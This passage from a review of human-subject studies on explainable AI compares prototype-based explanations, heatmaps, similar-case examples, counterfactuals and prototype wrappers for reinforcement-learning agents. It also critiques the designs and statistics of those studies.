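The study also had no group without explanations, because with the species names hidden, those participants would have had no basis for their answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. That is plausible, but without such a group the study can't show that the explanations caused the high acceptance.

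### Whether people see the same similarities

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no relationship with the model's own scores (a correlation of 0.06). For ProtoPNet, they compared rankings and found no significant relationship. The ProtoPNet result is less conclusive because one of the two rank correlations was fairly large (0.52 in absolute value) and might have been significant in a larger test.

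In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised HIVE's design for relying on detailed similarity ratings, which they considered unreliable, and for hiding the scores that ProtoPNet uses. In their own experiments, people saw two pairs of patches at a time and chose the pair with similar patches, both pairs or neither. The researchers tested six prototype systems on three sets of images and still reached much the same conclusion as the HIVE study. People considered only 40.4 percent of ProtoPNet's matches similar, and 43.0 percent of those from TesNet, the best system.

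In a test by Davoodi and colleagues, people correctly predicted ProtoPNet's decisions 96.0 percent of the time. The researchers listed the ten best prototype matches for each photograph, along with the strength of each match and a number standing for its class. A participant could pick the most common number without looking at the pictures. The researchers also left out photographs for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's decision. The result shows that people can follow the arithmetic of a short scoring sheet, but not that they can check whether the matches make sense.

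ProtoPool did much worse, at 48.8 percent. It shares prototypes between classes, so each match came with three class numbers instead of one. Ten prototypes were enough to reproduce only 12 percent of its decisions.

Smaller studies also suggest that single patches are hard to interpret. In the user study by Ma and colleagues, people who saw several patches for each prototype were right 62.1 percent of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were right 51.5 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) had only 15 participants, who found 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's completely useful for identifying a class.

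### Heatmaps against similar cases

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did hold the model fixed. They used a single network, ResNet-34, and asked 320 people without special training whether its labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. Depending on their group, they saw nothing else or one of these:

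- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score;
- a heatmap of the most noticeable object, made by a program that ignored the classifier;
- the three training images from the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the network's latent space.

The similar images are a post-hoc explanation, like those of a twin system. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

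| Help shown | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM. Every group saw three random examples of the predicted class before answering, so the advantage must come from showing the most similar ones. The heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM, so any benefit from Grad-CAM probably didn't come from showing anything specific to the network.

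On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. The network mislabeled two-thirds of the images, and half of those errors were on images whose pixels Nguyen and colleagues had altered to fool it. Somebody who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time. All the groups did worse than that on dogs, so people were far too willing to accept the network's answer.

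Much of the harm came from the altered dog photographs. The similar images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the real one, and people accepted the wrong label. This is consistent with the effect Ford and colleagues found with digits. The confidence score alone worked best on these photographs.

The results differ for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, where the network is mostly right. For dogs, a program that accepted every label above a set confidence was right 81.1 percent of the time. People shown similar images reached 82.9 percent, and every other group did worse than the program. For ImageNet, the program reached 80.8 percent, people shown only the confidence score reached 84.8, and people shown heatmaps reached up to 88.8. About half of the best heatmap group's gain over the program therefore came from adding a person, without any explanation.

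Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the five who saw Grad-CAM. The groups were very small, but the result agrees with the larger study.

A calculation by Guo and colleagues also supports using similar cases. They invented a decision about whether to biopsy a patient, based on real chest x-rays, and estimated how much a perfect reasoner could learn from each type of explanation alone. Similar cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all three were much less informative than the patient's full data.

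Researchers often score heatmaps automatically by checking whether they highlight the right object. Nguyen and colleagues found that the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22, and Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation. A developer who chose a heatmap method by these scores would learn very little about whether it helps people.

### Rules, feature scores and counterfactuals

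In 2003, Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues compared explanations based on similar cases with explanations based on rules, using predictions of blood-alcohol levels. Participants rated the case-based explanations significantly higher. The ratings suggest that people found the cases convincing, but a convincing explanation may not lead to better decisions.

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, measured both ratings and decisions. They studied predictive process monitoring, which forecasts how a business process will turn out, using loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. They trained one opaque model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. All 179 participants saw the same four predictions, two right and two wrong, and decided on each application before and after seeing an explanation.

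Each participant saw one of three post-hoc explanations: feature scores from LIME, an if-then rule from a method called Anchor, or a counterfactual from a method called DiCE, showing what would have changed the outcome. Chae and colleagues also told some people that the model was 96 percent accurate and others that it was 63 percent accurate, although it was the same model. The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of four:

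| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | Feature scores | 2.14 | 2.21 |
| 96 percent | Rule | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| 96 percent | Counterfactual | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| 63 percent | Feature scores | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| 63 percent | Rule | 2.39 | 2.52 |
| 63 percent | Counterfactual | 2.39 | 2.84 |

Chae and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals significantly improve decisions, especially when people believe the model is less accurate. However, counterfactuals got the worst ratings for satisfaction. Rules got the best ratings for satisfaction and simplicity but didn't improve decisions.

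The result for counterfactuals is doubtful for two reasons. The three groups who heard "96 percent" had been treated identically before the explanations, yet their averages ranged from 1.70 to 2.27, so chance differences between groups of about 30 people were larger than the improvement. Also, nobody made the second decision without an explanation, so some of the improvement could come from thinking again.

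The figures for the most successful group are also inconsistent. After seeing counterfactuals, its members made 2.84 correct decisions and agreed with the model 3.48 times on average. These averages add up to 6.32, but with two right and two wrong predictions, the total can't exceed 6. Accepting a right prediction adds a point to both scores, while a decision on a wrong one can add a point to only one score. At least one of the published averages must be wrong, possibly the one the main conclusion depends on.

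A simpler and probably more reliable finding is that most groups agreed with the model more than three times out of four, both before and after the explanations, although half of its predictions were wrong. Feature scores reduced agreement slightly, by 0.27 decisions on average, but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

### Trust and preference

People value explanations even when they gain little from them. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as automatic checkouts, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

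These answers fit Rudin's view that explanations matter most when the stakes are high. But the same participants had just accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw. If explanations don't help people catch errors, it would be a serious mistake to give up 10.9 points of accuracy for them in a self-driving car. Participants' ratings of their own understanding also fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned how well they had done.

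Rudin and colleagues argue that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that the right decision may be to distrust it. They don't treat trust itself as the goal, so by their standard, an explanation that made everyone more confident in a bad model would be a failure.

### Adding prototypes to a trained model

Some recent systems try to combine the two approaches by adding prototypes to a trained network without changing its predictions. Borycki and colleagues' ProDG does this for image classifiers. The numbers inside a network are usually hard to interpret individually, because a single visual feature affects many of them. ProDG therefore looks for a way to rewrite the same information so that each number responds mainly to one feature.

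It does this by rotating the latent space. Let $\Phi$ be the network's internal numbers for one place in an image, $W$ the weights of its last layer, and $U$ a rotation. ProDG multiplies the numbers by $U$ and changes the weights to cancel the effect:

$$Z=U\Phi,\qquad W'=WU^{T},\qquad W'Z=WU^{T}U\Phi=W\Phi$$

Suppose two numbers are 3 and 4, with weights 1 and 2, so the score is 11. A suitable rotation turns the numbers into 5 and 0 and the weights into 2.2 and 0.4. The score is still 11, but now all of it comes from the first number. Training looks for a single rotation that has this effect as often as possible across many images.

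ProDG then uses an image generator to create pictures that strongly activate each of the new numbers, and shows them as prototypes. It needs no training images, so a hospital could explain a model without showing anyone's scans. However, the generator may fail to draw something it has rarely seen, such as a rare condition, which would require a specialised generator instead.

Borycki and colleagues describe the method as absolutely faithful because the predictions stay exactly the same. That is true of the predictions, but every rotation leaves them unchanged, including rotations that produce meaningless prototypes. Unchanged predictions therefore don't show that the chosen prototypes are the right way to describe the network, or that a generated picture shows what a number responds to in a real photograph.

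In the user study, people chose which explanation matched a photograph. On ImageNet, they were right 73 percent of the time with ProDG and 57 percent with EPIC, an earlier method that takes its prototypes from real images. Both methods leave the classifier unchanged, so this comparison holds the model fixed. People scored 59 percent with InfoDisent, which changes the classifier. But the study used only three ImageNet photographs, and Borycki and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

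*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rotation for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It takes its prototypes from training images and needs about an hour of extra computation. The overlap between the predicted and correct areas, the usual measure of segmentation accuracy, stayed at 85.7 percent with PiPS, while two systems with built-in prototypes reduced it from 77.7 to about 72 percent. The built-in systems used an older network, so only the changes in overlap are comparable.

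Adamczyk and colleagues asked 26 people to rate the prototypes from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.60 for whether the feature was visible in the image, 3.56 for whether the prototypes in a row fitted together, and 3.15 for whether they resembled the image. The last score is barely above 3, which was labelled "partially similar" in the questionnaire. Participants did not have to find an error or predict the model's output, so the study can't show whether PiPS helps people do either.

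### Prototype wrappers for agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that drives a simulated car, by rewarding it for good results. Retraining such an agent with built-in prototypes can make it perform worse. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) instead put a wrapper called PW-Net around an already trained agent. The agent's network still turns each situation into a list of numbers. PW-Net compares this list with the lists for a few prototypes, which are example situations chosen by people, and the comparisons determine the action. The car might turn left because the road ahead resembles a stored left-hand bend.

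Kenny and colleagues describe PW-Net as interpretable by design, while Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as post-hoc. The explanation is built in for the wrapped agent, because comparisons with prototypes produce its actions, but it does not explain the original agent, which chose its actions without the prototypes and might have acted differently. *ProtoX*, which sorts an agent's behaviour into typical scenarios without changing the agent, is fully post-hoc.

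In Kenny and colleagues' user study, people given PW-Net performed better than those given standard explanations or an opaque agent, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. This is one of the few results that favour prototypes on both performance and trust, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from any change in the agent's behaviour.

Choosing the examples by hand takes expert knowledge, so Vamshi and Yang automated the choice. They run the trained agent, record its internal numbers and actions, and train a small network to group situations that lead to similar actions. The recorded situation closest to the learned centre of each group becomes the prototype for that action. The resulting agents performed as well as those with hand-picked prototypes.
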